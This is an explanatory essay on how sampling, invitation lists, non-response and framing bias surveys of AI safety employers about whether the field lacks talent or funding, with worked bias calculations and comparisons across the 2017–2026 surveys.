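# Sampling, framing and incentive biases in surveys of AI safety employers

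## What the surveys are and how they were carried out

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its employers are small non-profits, university groups, think tanks, government bodies and the safety teams of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). Since at least 2016, organisations that advise or train people for these jobs have asked leaders of employers which kinds of staff they lack and, in some years, how much money a hire is worth to them. A leader survey here is any questionnaire or set of interviews in which heads, managers or hiring staff report what their organisations need.

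A recurring claim in the results is that AI safety lacks people more than it lacks money. The published summary of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, lists this among the points on which attendees broadly agreed. The claim could lead someone with a well-paid job to retrain instead of donating, or a funder to pay for training programmes before anything else. Yet the jobs do not lack applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports 670 applications for a single special projects position at one organisation. There could still be a shortage if few of the applicants suit the job, but the case for it then rests heavily on what employers say.

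*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses a different kind of evidence, three years of advertisements from a careers website. Advertisements show which skills employers want, but not whether they would rather have had the money. People have mostly relied on asking leaders about that.

### Who runs them

Four organisations account for most of the surveys, and each also has something to gain from a reported shortage.

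80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It advises individuals, publishes a career guide and runs the job board that supplied those advertisements. It had 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then act on the answer. Its early surveys covered that movement's organisations. A less extensive survey in 2016 was followed by *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In 2025 it surveyed AI safety employers specifically, and it published the results in a newsletter, *Survey results*.

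The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and smaller meetings for the effective altruism movement, as well as the Summit on Existential Security. Most of the respondents in 2017 and 2018 came from its Leaders Forum. In 2019, the Centre and 80,000 Hours compiled the questionnaire together.

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation whose work includes surveys of the effective altruism community. In 2024 it worked with the other two to survey people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of decision-makers from organisations that build and support the movement.

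MATS Research trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors for some months. It has used interviews instead of questionnaires. In 2024, yams (a forum user name), Jones and colleagues published the first round as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Their aim was to check that the programme was producing the sort of people safety teams wanted. MATS repeated the interviews at the end of 2025.

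### The main surveys

The number of respondents stands in brackets after each survey; "EA" stands for effective altruism.

| Survey | Sponsor | How people were reached | Form | Response rate | Tables of results | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Leaders Forum, August 2017 (38) | 80,000 Hours | At the forum, then by email to groups that had not attended | Questionnaire | None stated | Yes | EA organisations |
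| EA Leaders Forum, June 2018 (37) | 80,000 Hours | At the forum, then by email to the previous year's participants | Questionnaire | About two-thirds | Yes | EA organisations |
| EA Leaders Forum, mid-2019 (33) | Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours | By email to forum invitees | Questionnaire | 33 of 56 (59%) | Yes | EA organisations |
| MATS, early 2024 (31) | MATS; write-up by yams and colleagues | Approach to "key figures"; no list | Interviews of 30 to 120 minutes | None stated | No | AI safety, mainly technical |
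| Meta Coordination Forum, 2024 (25, plus 7) | Rethink Priorities, Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours | The 25 at the forum; the 7 through a wider mailing | Questionnaire, shortened for the mailing | None for the forum; "low" for the mailing | Averages and charts | EA organisations |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 (38) | 80,000 Hours | Not described | Survey, format not described | None stated | No | AI safety |
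| MATS, late 2025 (23) | MATS | Organisations picked from MATS's knowledge of the field | Interviews | None stated | No | AI safety, mainly technical |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 (59) | Centre for Effective Altruism | Attendees, before the meeting | Questionnaire | None stated; the 59 are those who agreed to publication | Yes, though not on talent against funding | Existential risk and AI safety |

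In 2017 organisations rated themselves 2.5 out of 4 for being "talent constrained" (roughly, held back by a lack of suitable staff) and 1.2 for being held back by a lack of money. The scores rose to 2.8 and 1.5 in 2018 and changed little in the 2019 survey. In early 2024 MATS's interviewees mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly on an existing research plan. The forum respondents later that year ranked leadership and strategy first among skills. In 2025 the leaders who answered 80,000 Hours had trouble finding chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, among others, while MATS's interviewees were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. The Summit questionnaire covered how large the risk is, when human-level AI will arrive and how to divide resources between problems.

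It seems to be the most recent sizeable questionnaire, and later studies have used interviews. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to get into the field and only seven with organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment. An earlier round of the same project is one of the few to report both how many organisations were approached and how many took part. The interviewers approached about 20 organisations, twelve replied, and the findings rest on seven interviews and one written response.

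*Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) is a smaller exercise, based on a small number of semi-structured interviews with people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI labs. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is also small, and was published by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. It reports conversations with hiring managers in research, policy and communications but does not otherwise describe its method.

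### Effective altruism surveys and AI safety surveys

Half of the surveys in the table are about effective altruism rather than AI safety employers specifically, and these have the fullest published figures on talent and money. The distinction is easy to miss because many AI safety organisations began within effective altruism or take money from its donors, and some of them appear in the samples.

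Few respondents came from organisations that work mainly on AI. In 2018 there were five among the 37 respondents listed by 80,000 Hours, one each from AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI. A few more came from bodies that do some AI research among other things, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The rest included charity evaluators, an animal welfare think tank and 80,000 Hours itself. The 2017 sample had three people from organisations working mainly on AI, none of them at a frontier lab, and the 2019 sample had two, counting only the organisations that were named.

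The 2018 respondents as a group said they were short of people more than money, but they were describing a movement in which AI safety was only one line of work. The same might have been true of AI safety employers. Five respondents are too few to establish that, and 80,000 Hours did not publish their answers separately.

The 2024 forum survey raises a similar difficulty. Rethink Priorities notes that the organisers selected attendees with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding decisions. Someone who knows a lot about fundraising for effective altruism may know little about hiring machine learning engineers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the public evidence, cites the forum's high rating for leadership skills but adds that it is unclear how far the rating applies to AI safety.

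MATS and 80,000 Hours surveyed AI safety employers but published no counts. MATS accurately describes its 2025 work as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and warns that its governance findings rest on fewer interviews than its technical findings. The Summit's attendees were "leaders and key thinkers" on existential risk and AI safety, a description that can include people who employ nobody.

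### Bias and random error

Survey researchers have standard names for the errors that can affect such results. The 2018 survey, the best documented of the early ones, can illustrate most of these errors.

The **target population** is the full set of employers or leaders that a conclusion is meant to describe. 80,000 Hours said its target was at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and whose founders strongly identified with effective altruism. It added some community leaders who worked elsewhere.

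The **sampling frame** is the list from which respondents come. In 2018 it was in effect the Leaders Forum guest list plus the previous year's participants.

**Coverage error** arises when part of the target population is missing from that list. Its size depends on which population a claim is about. By 80,000 Hours' own account, the 2018 list included nearly all the organisations it wanted to describe. But the list left out a very large share of all AI safety employers, and nobody can say exactly how many because no one has a full register of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* could not find a reliable 2026 estimate of how many people work in the field.

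**Non-response bias** arises when the people who answer differ from those who received the questionnaire and did not. Its size follows from simple arithmetic:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

Suppose the third who did not respond in 2018 would have given talent constraint an average score of 1.9, compared with 2.8 among those who did respond. The bias would then be one-third of 0.9, or 0.3 points, and the true average for everyone on the list would be 2.5. That would not change the conclusion. To erase the 1.3-point gap between the talent and funding scores, the nonrespondents would have had to rate funding as the worse problem by an average of 2.6 points on a 0-to-4 scale, which is hard to believe.

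However, the calculation assumes that all 37 respondents answered the question. Respondents often skipped questions, and each question received 25 answers on average. If 25 people answered this one, more than half of those on the list did not. The reversal needed among them would still be strong but no longer absurd, since they would have had to lean towards money by only about 1.1 points.

**Random error** is the scatter that comes from chance, such as who was in the room, who had time to answer, and whether someone wrote 3 when on another day they would have written 2. It pushes some results up and others down, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of independent answers, so four times as many answers halve it. A bias pushes results in the same direction every time, and collecting more answers from the same list doesn't reduce it.

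With 59 respondents, the Summit questionnaire should have about a third less random error than the 2024 forum questionnaire, which had 25, other things being equal. But both reached their respondents through meetings for selected guests, and a larger sample doesn't remove any bias from that selection. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that the lack of change gave it more confidence in the 2017 results. Similar results in both years are evidence against random error, but very weak evidence against bias, because many of the same organisations and some of the same people answered both times.

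### From invitation to published claim

Error can enter a survey at every stage, from listing the people to ask to reporting the results. In 2018, 80,000 Hours decided whom it wanted to describe, then worked from a list that only partly matched that group. About a third of the people on the list did not answer. Some who did answer misunderstood a question about the benefits of a larger pool of candidates, considering only their own organisation when 80,000 Hours had meant the world as a whole. Many probably answered by intuition, as 80,000 Hours itself warned. 80,000 Hours then averaged the replies, summarised the averages, and used the summary to inform its career recommendations.

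Care at a later stage of a survey cannot make up for a mistake at an earlier one. If researchers survey the wrong people, for example, asking clear questions will not correct the sample.

An interviewer can explain a question and ask what an answer meant, which ought to reduce misunderstanding. But the interviewer also decides what conclusions to draw from the conversations. In MATS's 2025 study, one person, John Teichman, conducted all 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. yams and colleagues call their findings a "distilled consensus" of what 31 people said. Without counts, a reader cannot tell whether a given need came up in 25 of the conversations or in six.

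The Summit shows how far a published claim can drift from the questionnaire beside it. The statement that talent is the binding constraint appears in the same document as the survey results, a few paragraphs below the tables, and it would be natural to assume that 59 people had voted on it. They had not. It comes from a summary of themes in memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, with no figure for how many memos took that view or how many disagreed. (An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the document, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.)

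Descriptions of the respondents can also change. The newsletter described the 38 respondents of 2025 as "people running top organisations", but *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a later repost, calls them hiring managers in its title. One person may well be both in a small organisation, but in a large one the director and the hiring manager can have quite different views of what the organisation lacks.

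Finally, other writers repeat and combine the claims. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges that it relies on a few prolific sources, especially MATS. It cites Teichman's interviews as evidence of a shortage of senior researchers and BlueDot's research as confirmation. Neither MATS nor BlueDot names the organisations it spoke to, so readers can't tell whether the two sets of hiring managers were independent.

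## How respondents are chosen

Most of the leaders who answered the questionnaires had first been invited to a meeting, so the people who chose the guests largely decided who could answer. Organisers want guests who will be useful to one another for a few days, and such a group can differ considerably from a representative sample of employers.

### Invitation lists

*Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes how the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) chose guests for an earlier summit. A committee of eight advisers picked some of them based on their work and how much they could help other attendees. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who might be less well known elsewhere in the community, though this could only add people whom those 25 already knew. CEA planned for about 160 attendees and said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. The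 2026 invitations may have worked differently.

In 2016 CEA invited about 100 people to the Leaders Forum, and 62 came. From 2017 it concentrated on building the movement and invited fewer people, so the respondents to the 2017, 2018 and 2019 questionnaires all came from smaller lists. For the 2019 forum, one CEA staff member drew up a long list with suggestions from outside advisers, and three people then voted on the names.

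A meeting's theme also affects who is invited. In *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, Rodriguez, Thomson and Labenz (2024) expected about 40 leaders of community-building organisations and projects to attend. An organiser explained in the comments on CEA's announcement that CEA chose branding and funding as themes partly because attendees saw them as two of the community's biggest challenges. CEA then invited some people because they worked in communications and fundraising. The median respondent valued outreach to very rich people at 7.5 times outreach to students at top universities, and outreach to sympathetic media at 5.5 times. Rethink Priorities warns that the event's focus may have influenced these results. Some influence is to be expected, since professional fundraisers are likely to think well of fundraising.

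Guest lists also change from year to year, which can make it look as if opinions have changed. Between 2023 and 2024, agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas fell by over one point on a seven-point scale, a large drop that was statistically significant even with so few respondents. Rethink Priorities notes that the drop could reflect different invitees rather than a shift among decision-makers. Similarly, if leaders at one year's meeting report a greater need for managers than the year before, managers may have become scarcer, or the organisers may have invited more people who run large teams.

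### Follow-up emails and referrals

The surveyors knew that their meetings left some people out, so several also sent the questionnaire by email. How much this helps depends on who gets the email. In 2018 it went to the previous year's participants, most of whom had already been on a guest list. The wider mailing in 2024 was a better idea, but it drew only seven responses. Part of the reason is probably that attendees had 30 minutes of the meeting set aside for the questionnaire, while people who got it by email had to find the time themselves.

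The few answers from the mailing offer a useful comparison because those people were recruited differently. Their median organisation could have used an extra $1 million over the next year, against $5 million at the forum, which Rethink Priorities attributes to their smaller size. Rethink Priorities also thought the wider group might put a lower money value on hires, in case the forum drew on unusually rich organisations, but it found no sign of that. Only five people answered those questions, so this is weak evidence that recruiting through the forum didn't inflate the surveys' estimates of what hires are worth.

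In 2019 the questionnaire went to everyone invited to the forum, and some people answered it without attending. A CEA staff member later said that the list of organisations would have looked more diverse if every invitee had replied. If so, the sample narrowed both when CEA chose whom to invite and when some invitees didn't reply.

Interviewers have no list of respondents to choose from, so they rely on people they know, people they have heard of and people whom others suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of opinion in the field, describes this more openly than most. Its interviewer looked for a range of opinions and backgrounds, for senior people, and for people who were easy to track down. Ease of contact probably affects who is chosen in most interview studies of AI safety employers. It favours people who work near the interviewer or go to the same conferences.

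### Refusals and consent

The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* approached people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, but none of them was available. Many participants criticised the institute, so the study contains a lot of criticism of it and very little of its own view. A few missing respondents bias the results more when they share a distinctive view.

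Refusals could make a staffing survey understate or overstate the shortage. Leaders who are badly short of staff have little time for questionnaires, and if they drop out, the survey understates the shortage. But leaders looking for staff also have a reason to answer. When an optional question on the 2018 form asked how 80,000 Hours and others could help organisations get people or money, one respondent asked for referrals of talent and another for the names of programmers.

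The Summit's organisers published only the answers of people who agreed to publication. They acknowledged that this added to the bias from attendance, but they did not say how many people had refused. Three or four refusals would hardly matter, but 30 could matter a lot, especially if the people who refused were those whose employers watch what they say in public.

Most of the 2018 respondents asked 80,000 Hours to anonymise their answers before sharing them, and it did not release individual responses. This probably made people more willing to answer, but nobody outside can regroup the answers by type of employer to see whether the results hold.

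### The size of the bias

All of these steps come down to one number for each leader, which is the chance that the leader's answer ends up in the published results. For someone who never gets an invitation or an email, it is zero. If "responding" means getting through every step, then:

selection bias = covariance(chance of responding, answer) ÷ average chance of responding

The bias is how far the average among respondents tends to be above the true average for everyone. Covariance measures whether two things rise and fall together, so here it is positive if the leaders most likely to respond also tend to give higher answers, and zero if there is no such tendency. The non-response formula given earlier is the special case in which each person's chance of responding is either 0 or 1.

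Suppose a field has 100 leaders, and 50 of them belong to the social circles that organisers invite guests from. Each of these insiders has a 0.6 chance of responding and would rate talent constraint at 3 out of 4. The 50 outsiders each have a 0.2 chance of responding and would rate it at 2. The true average rating is 2.5, and the average chance of responding is 0.4.

The covariance is the average, across all leaders, of each leader's distance from the average chance multiplied by the same leader's distance from the average rating. This product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for an insider and −0.2 × −0.5 = 0.1 for an outsider, so the covariance is 0.1 and the bias is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. A direct count gives the same answer, since about 30 insiders and 10 outsiders would respond, and their average rating would be 2.75.

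Suppose the surveyor sends reminders that multiply everyone's chance of responding by 1.5. About 60 people respond instead of 40, and the average is still 2.75. If the reminders went only to outsiders and raised their chance to 0.6, the bias would disappear. So a higher response rate reduces the bias only if it makes the chances more equal.

Defenders of the surveys can also use the formula. If insiders and outsiders would give the same answer to a question, the bias on that question is zero, however unrepresentative the list of invitees. A critic of the list therefore needs some reason to think that the missing leaders would have answered differently. Nobody knows what they would have said, and the best way to find out is to ask some of them, as 80,000 Hours did in 2018.

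### The second sample of 2018

One respondent to 80,000 Hours' 2017 *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, who worked at an organisation between animal welfare and work on the far future, commented that the sample might not represent the movement's leaders very well.

The 2018 test used a question about donations, not staff. The effective altruism movement had four donation funds, one each for community-building, the long-term future (which includes AI safety), animal welfare, and global health and development. Respondents said how large a donation to each of the other funds would do as much good as $1,000 to the community fund. 80,000 Hours turned the answers into scores, with the community fund fixed at 100. The median scores were 167 for the Long-Term Future Fund, 10 for the Animal Welfare Fund and 5 for the global health fund.

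This was very different from opinion in the wider movement. In a 2017 survey of 1,450 of its members, 41% had named poverty reduction as their top priority. 80,000 Hours considered several explanations. The leaders might have heard better arguments, or they might have reached their view for bad reasons, such as intellectual fashion. The forum's organisers might also have invited too many people who already cared most about the long-term future.

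80,000 Hours first sorted the respondents by what they worked on. Ten worked on the long-term future, four on animal welfare and two on poverty, and most of the rest worked in movement-building or research on priorities. These counts couldn't show whether the sample was skewed, because people often go and work on the problem they think is most important. 80,000 Hours then recalculated the results with one vote per organisation, split between its respondents. None of the conclusions changed much, so they didn't depend on a few organisations having too many respondents. The recalculation couldn't correct for leaving out organisations that were never on the list.

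80,000 Hours contacted 20 people who worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended at some point. All had thought of themselves primarily as effective altruists before taking their jobs. Thirteen replied. Two said they did not know enough about the long-term future to judge the long-term future fund, and the other 11 rated all four funds. Of those 11, six worked in animal welfare and five in poverty.

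| Fund | Main sample (27) | Animal and poverty staff (11 to 13) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 133 | 23 |
| Global Health and Development | 5 | 33 | 10 |

*Median scores; the community fund is fixed at 100.*

The Animal Welfare Fund scored 13 times as high in the second sample as in the first, going from a tenth of the community fund's value to a third more than it. The only difference was which leaders and staff within one movement were asked. Within the second sample, scores for the Animal Welfare Fund ranged from 10 to 1,000. The first sample's score of 10 therefore largely reflected who was asked, and was not a reliable measure of what effective altruists in professional jobs thought.

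80,000 Hours nevertheless judged its main conclusion, about the order of the funds, fairly robust, and it had decent reasons. In the combined sample, the long-term and community funds still came well ahead of the other two. About half of the animal and poverty staff thought that the long-term or community fund was the best of the four, whereas nobody in the main sample who worked on movement-building or the long-term future thought that work on global poverty was equally effective. If people had simply favoured their own field, one would expect the animal and poverty staff to be just as dismissive of the others' work.

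The combined figures pool responses from groups of 27 and 11 people, and a different mix would give different medians. But the published votes for the best fund suggest that the top fund would stay the same under quite large changes in the mix. The Long-Term Future Fund got 67% of the votes in the main sample and 21% in the second, while the Animal Welfare Fund got 4% and 35%. If the two groups counted equally, the Long-Term Future Fund would still win by 44% to about 20%. The Animal Welfare Fund would come first only if the main sample made up less than about a fifth of the total.

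The effect of using a broader list is harder to predict. The second sample contained only people who had identified with effective altruism before they took their jobs. Neither list included people who joined an animal charity after an ordinary career in animal protection, and they seem likely to favour animal work more strongly.

Nine people in the second group also rated how constrained their organisations were by talent and funding, averaging 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding on a scale of 1 to 5. The main sample had used a scale of 0 to 4. Subtracting one point from the second group's averages makes them roughly comparable, at 2.6 for talent and 1.6 for funding, against 2.8 and 1.5 in the main sample. The averages are close, which supports the claim that the shortage of suitable people was not limited to the forum's guests. The medians support it less, because the second group's median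 was 3 out of 5 for both talent and funding.

Respondents also said how much compensation they would need if a typical recent hire had to stop working for three years. For a senior hire, the median was $3 million in the main sample and $275,000 among the six animal and poverty staff who answered. For a junior hire, the medians were $450,000 and $37,500. Six people is a very small sample, and salaries and budgets at these charities may have been smaller. Still, the two groups differed more than tenfold on the value of a hire while roughly agreeing on whether people were scarcer than money, so the choice of whom to invite can badly bias the answers to one question and have little effect on another.

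Others defended the leaders' priorities by comparing them with the results of larger surveys. *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* found that the leaders' priorities resembled those of the movement's most engaged members. It noted that this might be circular, because it had measured engagement partly by whether someone worked at an effective altruism organisation or attended the movement's conferences, and both may be harder for people who do not share the movement's priorities. It also found similar priorities among users of the movement's online forum. That helps a little, though people who dislike the prevailing views may also spend less time on the forum.

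### The 2026 Summit survey

The argument over the 2026 Summit concerned both who was invited and what the guests read before they answered. Attendees received the questionnaire in February, before the meeting. One question asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems "on the current margin", which readers interpreted differently. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on the danger that a person or small group could use AI to seize power. The organisers presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers", but warned that the risk estimates came from a self-selected group.

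A reader called Jan objected in the comments that the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, which he named after effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers had then recommended memos to the guests. In some of the most widely read memos, well-known members of the same cluster argued for more work on seizures of power. The poll followed, and then a write-up that presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. Jan guessed that the invited cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He still found the survey useful in some sense, but mostly for amplifying views that were already prominent.

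Ollie Rodriguez, who works on events at CEA, accepted in his reply that the organisers had selected for certain beliefs, but thought this fair for an event about existential risk. He agreed that some talks and popular memos had stressed seizures of power, and that some people had answered after reading them, but he thought the effect was smaller than Jan implied. The organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start. They had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of their picks had done worse than others. Rodriguez had wanted a survey partly because he kept hearing disagreements about where resources should go, so many attendees would already have thought about the question. He did not have full data, but thought many had probably answered before they engaged with the memos or saw the full agenda.

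This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the memos changed people's minds, and the organisers could check it by comparing early answers with late ones. If people who answered in the first few days were just as keen on work against seizures of power, the memos probably made little difference. The answer is weaker against the complaint about invitations, because although the organisers don't rank the memos themselves, they invited the people whose votes do.

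Another commenter thought Rodriguez had misunderstood Jan. Many people who worry about existential risk are outside the cluster Jan described, and the commenter listed five other groups: people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study safety in terms of politics and many interacting AI systems, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented.

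The same commenter was more worried about who counted as a leader, because only a few people in each group set its direction and a gathering as large as the Summit averages their views with those of many others. The commenter suggested asking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score. This test is sensible for a survey of ideas but would be less useful for a survey of staffing, because the best-known critic of a consensus may not employ anyone.

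A third commenter pointed out that people who expect advanced AI to be far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so choosing guests carefully would not bring them in. Forecasts at the Summit were close together. When asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025, half of the respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036. Another reader compared this with an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which the middle half of the answers to a broadly similar question ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys and the questions were not identical, which could account for much of the gap between the dates. These differences seem less likely to explain why the Summit range spanned five years and the researchers' range more than 75.

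The claim that talent, not funding, holds AI safety back came from the attendees' memos rather than a survey question, so the argument in the comments doesn't bear on it directly. The write-up's opening summary presents the claim as something attendees broadly agree on, in a sentence that doesn't mention the memos.

The claim therefore went through a different selection process from the survey answers. An attendee had to write a memo that mentioned staffing, and whoever summarised the memos had to decide that enough of them agreed. Attendees who run training programmes or have struggled to hire seem more likely than others to write about a lack of talent. Rodriguez's point that many people answered the survey before reading the memos doesn't address this bias, because the memos are the evidence for the claim.

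### Referrals and hidden shortages

Referrals affect both how organisations hire and how surveyors find respondents, and the two can interact. The best source on this is the first round of the project behind *New talent is coming to AI safety*, published in 2026. That round concerned generalists, people who build organisations, run operations or manage research programmes. It collected seven interviews and one written response from at most seven people, because one participant was interviewed twice. Most worked in field-building (recruiting, training and connecting people for AI safety work) or governance, and few in technical research.

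The two interviewers disclosed their own stake. Both were generalists trying to move into AI safety at their own expense. They had begun with the idea of a fellowship for people in their position, and they planned to build some kind of programme once they understood the problem. They wrote that this made them likely to see a gap. They also thought that people tend to say more about a problem than about its absence, and for the same reason an organisation with no hiring trouble may not bother to reply. They tried to limit these biases by discussing solutions as little as possible and by publicly inviting people to contradict them.

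Nearly all the participants said or implied that they usually found generalists through personal connections. One leader at a small, established research organisation said that finding such staff was not among its main challenges. It had recently solved an operations problem by hiring someone through a referral. Others described open hiring rounds that brought in few suitable people. The interviewers thought both accounts could be true. An organisation that has just filled its vacancy through a friend may not notice a shortage across the field until that person leaves.

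This could make leader surveys understate a shortage. People invited to leaders' meetings probably know more potential recruits than other leaders do, so they can fill more vacancies through contacts. Leaders without such contacts would report more difficulty hiring but are less likely to receive the questionnaire. In the formula, the covariance would be negative.

The opposite effect is equally plausible. An employer who looks only among acquaintances can run out of candidates quickly and report a shortage, even though strangers could do the job. The study offers some support for this too, reporting that hiring managers who have spent their careers inside AI safety or effective altruism find it hard to judge experience in consulting, government or industry. If so, the invited leaders might report more shortage than others, and searching more widely would do more to fix it than training more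 people. Seven people are too few to show which effect is larger.

### Europeans and Mandarin speakers

Similar doubts apply to a more specific result from the 2025 survey. Barnes lists four kinds of people whom AI safety employers had trouble finding: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

About 450 million people live in the European Union and more than a billion speak Mandarin, so the employers must have lacked Europeans and Mandarin speakers who also understood AI safety, wanted the job and had come to their attention. How hard such people are to find depends on where the employer is. A think tank in Washington that wants to study Chinese policy may know few Mandarin speakers, whereas an organisation in Beijing would hardly think of Mandarin as a skill to recruit for. Similarly, an employer in London or San Francisco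 may struggle to find a suitable European for a job in Brussels, while one already in Brussels may know several.

The reported shortage of Europeans and Mandarin speakers might partly reflect who answered. If most of the 38 respondents worked in the United States and Britain, they may have been reporting the limits of their own networks. This is only a hypothesis, because Barnes does not give the respondents' locations or the number who mentioned each profile. A simpler explanation is that AI safety grew up mainly in English-speaking countries and few people elsewhere have trained for it. If any of the employers were based in continental Europe or East Asia, 80,000 Hours could test the hypothesis by comparing their answers with the rest. If those employers found Europeans or Mandarin speakers just as hard to hire, the shortage would look real.

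## Employers the samples leave out

A survey can miss a whole type of employer as well as a region. Most respondents to the early leader surveys came from non-profits, and far fewer came from frontier labs, universities or governments.

### The published lists

80,000 Hours listed its respondents' employers in 2017 and 2018, and Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, did the same for 2019. The three surveys included very few people from AI labs, even considering that they covered effective altruism organisations in general.

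| Survey | Respondents | Frontier labs | University centres | Government | Employer not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 2018 | 37 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2019 | 33 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The two lab respondents in 2018 worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the one in 2019 worked at DeepMind. A few more lab employees may be among the respondents whose employers weren't named. In 2017, six respondents were listed as "Other", mostly researchers, and two more were counted in the total but not listed. In 2018, five respondents had no named employer, and even if all five worked at labs, labs would have supplied only seven of the 37 respondents. In 2019, Gertler withheld three employers because they were so small that naming them would probably have identified the respondent, so they weren't large labs. The other three respondents without a named employer that year were major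 donors or advisers.

The samples include more people from universities, but nearly all of them worked at three centres: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. None of these is a computer science department. The one exception was a 2018 respondent from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which 80,000 Hours had listed in 2017 as outside its sample. The surveys reached almost no ordinary machine learning professors.

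Leaving out governments mattered less then than it would now. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates how many organisations and staff the field has, dates the UK's AI Security Institute to 2023 and the European AI Office to 2024. Nearly half of the technical organisations in its tables began in 2023 or later, so a list of employers goes out of date quickly.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to learn about some of the missing employers by asking other people. Respondents put a money value on adding someone who could get, for example, a safety research job at OpenAI or DeepMind, or a senior AI-related post in the US government. 80,000 Hours said it especially wanted these figures for employers that couldn't answer for themselves.

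The question about skills had a similar problem. Seven respondents said their own organisation would need more government and policy experts, while 23 said the movement as a whole would. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether those 23 wanted the experts to work in government, do policy work at organisations outside the movement, or found new organisations. The list includes no government employers, which could have said how many such experts they wanted to hire.

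The later surveys of AI safety employers may have better coverage, but outsiders can't check. yams and colleagues promised all 31 interviewees anonymity and did not attribute any view to an organisation. MATS's 2025 interviews included labs, government bodies, funders, think tanks, non-profits and safety companies, but MATS did not say how many of each. The people "running top organisations" whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 sound more like directors of non-profits than leaders of safety teams at labs.

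Surveys that invite staff at AI labs may still get few answers from them. In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind, and 19 answered. The published employer names refer to the 54 people invited, so the 19 who answered could have come mostly from non-profits.

### How a missing group changes the result

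The error from leaving employers off the list has the same form as non-response bias:

coverage error = share of the target population missing × (average among included employers − average among missing employers)

If *m* is the missing share, the true average is (1 − *m*) × the included average + *m* × the missing average. The survey measures the included average, and subtracting the true average from it gives the formula.

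Suppose labs do 40% of the hiring in AI safety, and 20% of hiring managers at labs name a certain skill as a need, compared with 60% elsewhere. A survey that leaves out all the labs would give a result of 60%, but the true figure would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44%. The survey's result would be 16 points too high even if every employer on its list answered.

An error this large can also change how skills rank. If 50% of hiring managers in both groups named some other skill, the survey would rank that skill second even though more employers need it.

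The right unit for measuring what a survey leaves out depends on the claim. Labs are a tiny fraction of AI safety organisations but a larger fraction of jobs, and job seekers care more about jobs. The size of the error depends on both the share left out and how much the missing employers' needs differ from those of the employers sampled.

### Whether employers need different people

yams and colleagues divided researchers into three rough types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results. "Connectors" use theory to come up with new directions for experiments. "Amplifiers" know enough to be useful as researchers but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating. The interviews suggested these priorities:

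| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

A survey that left out labs and covered only small organisations could still have found the labs' main need, because iterators come first both at labs and at the smallest organisations. The exception is organisations with 10 to 30 staff, which began to need managers badly as they approached about 20 people. Judging by these rankings, an employer's size may matter more than whether it is a lab.

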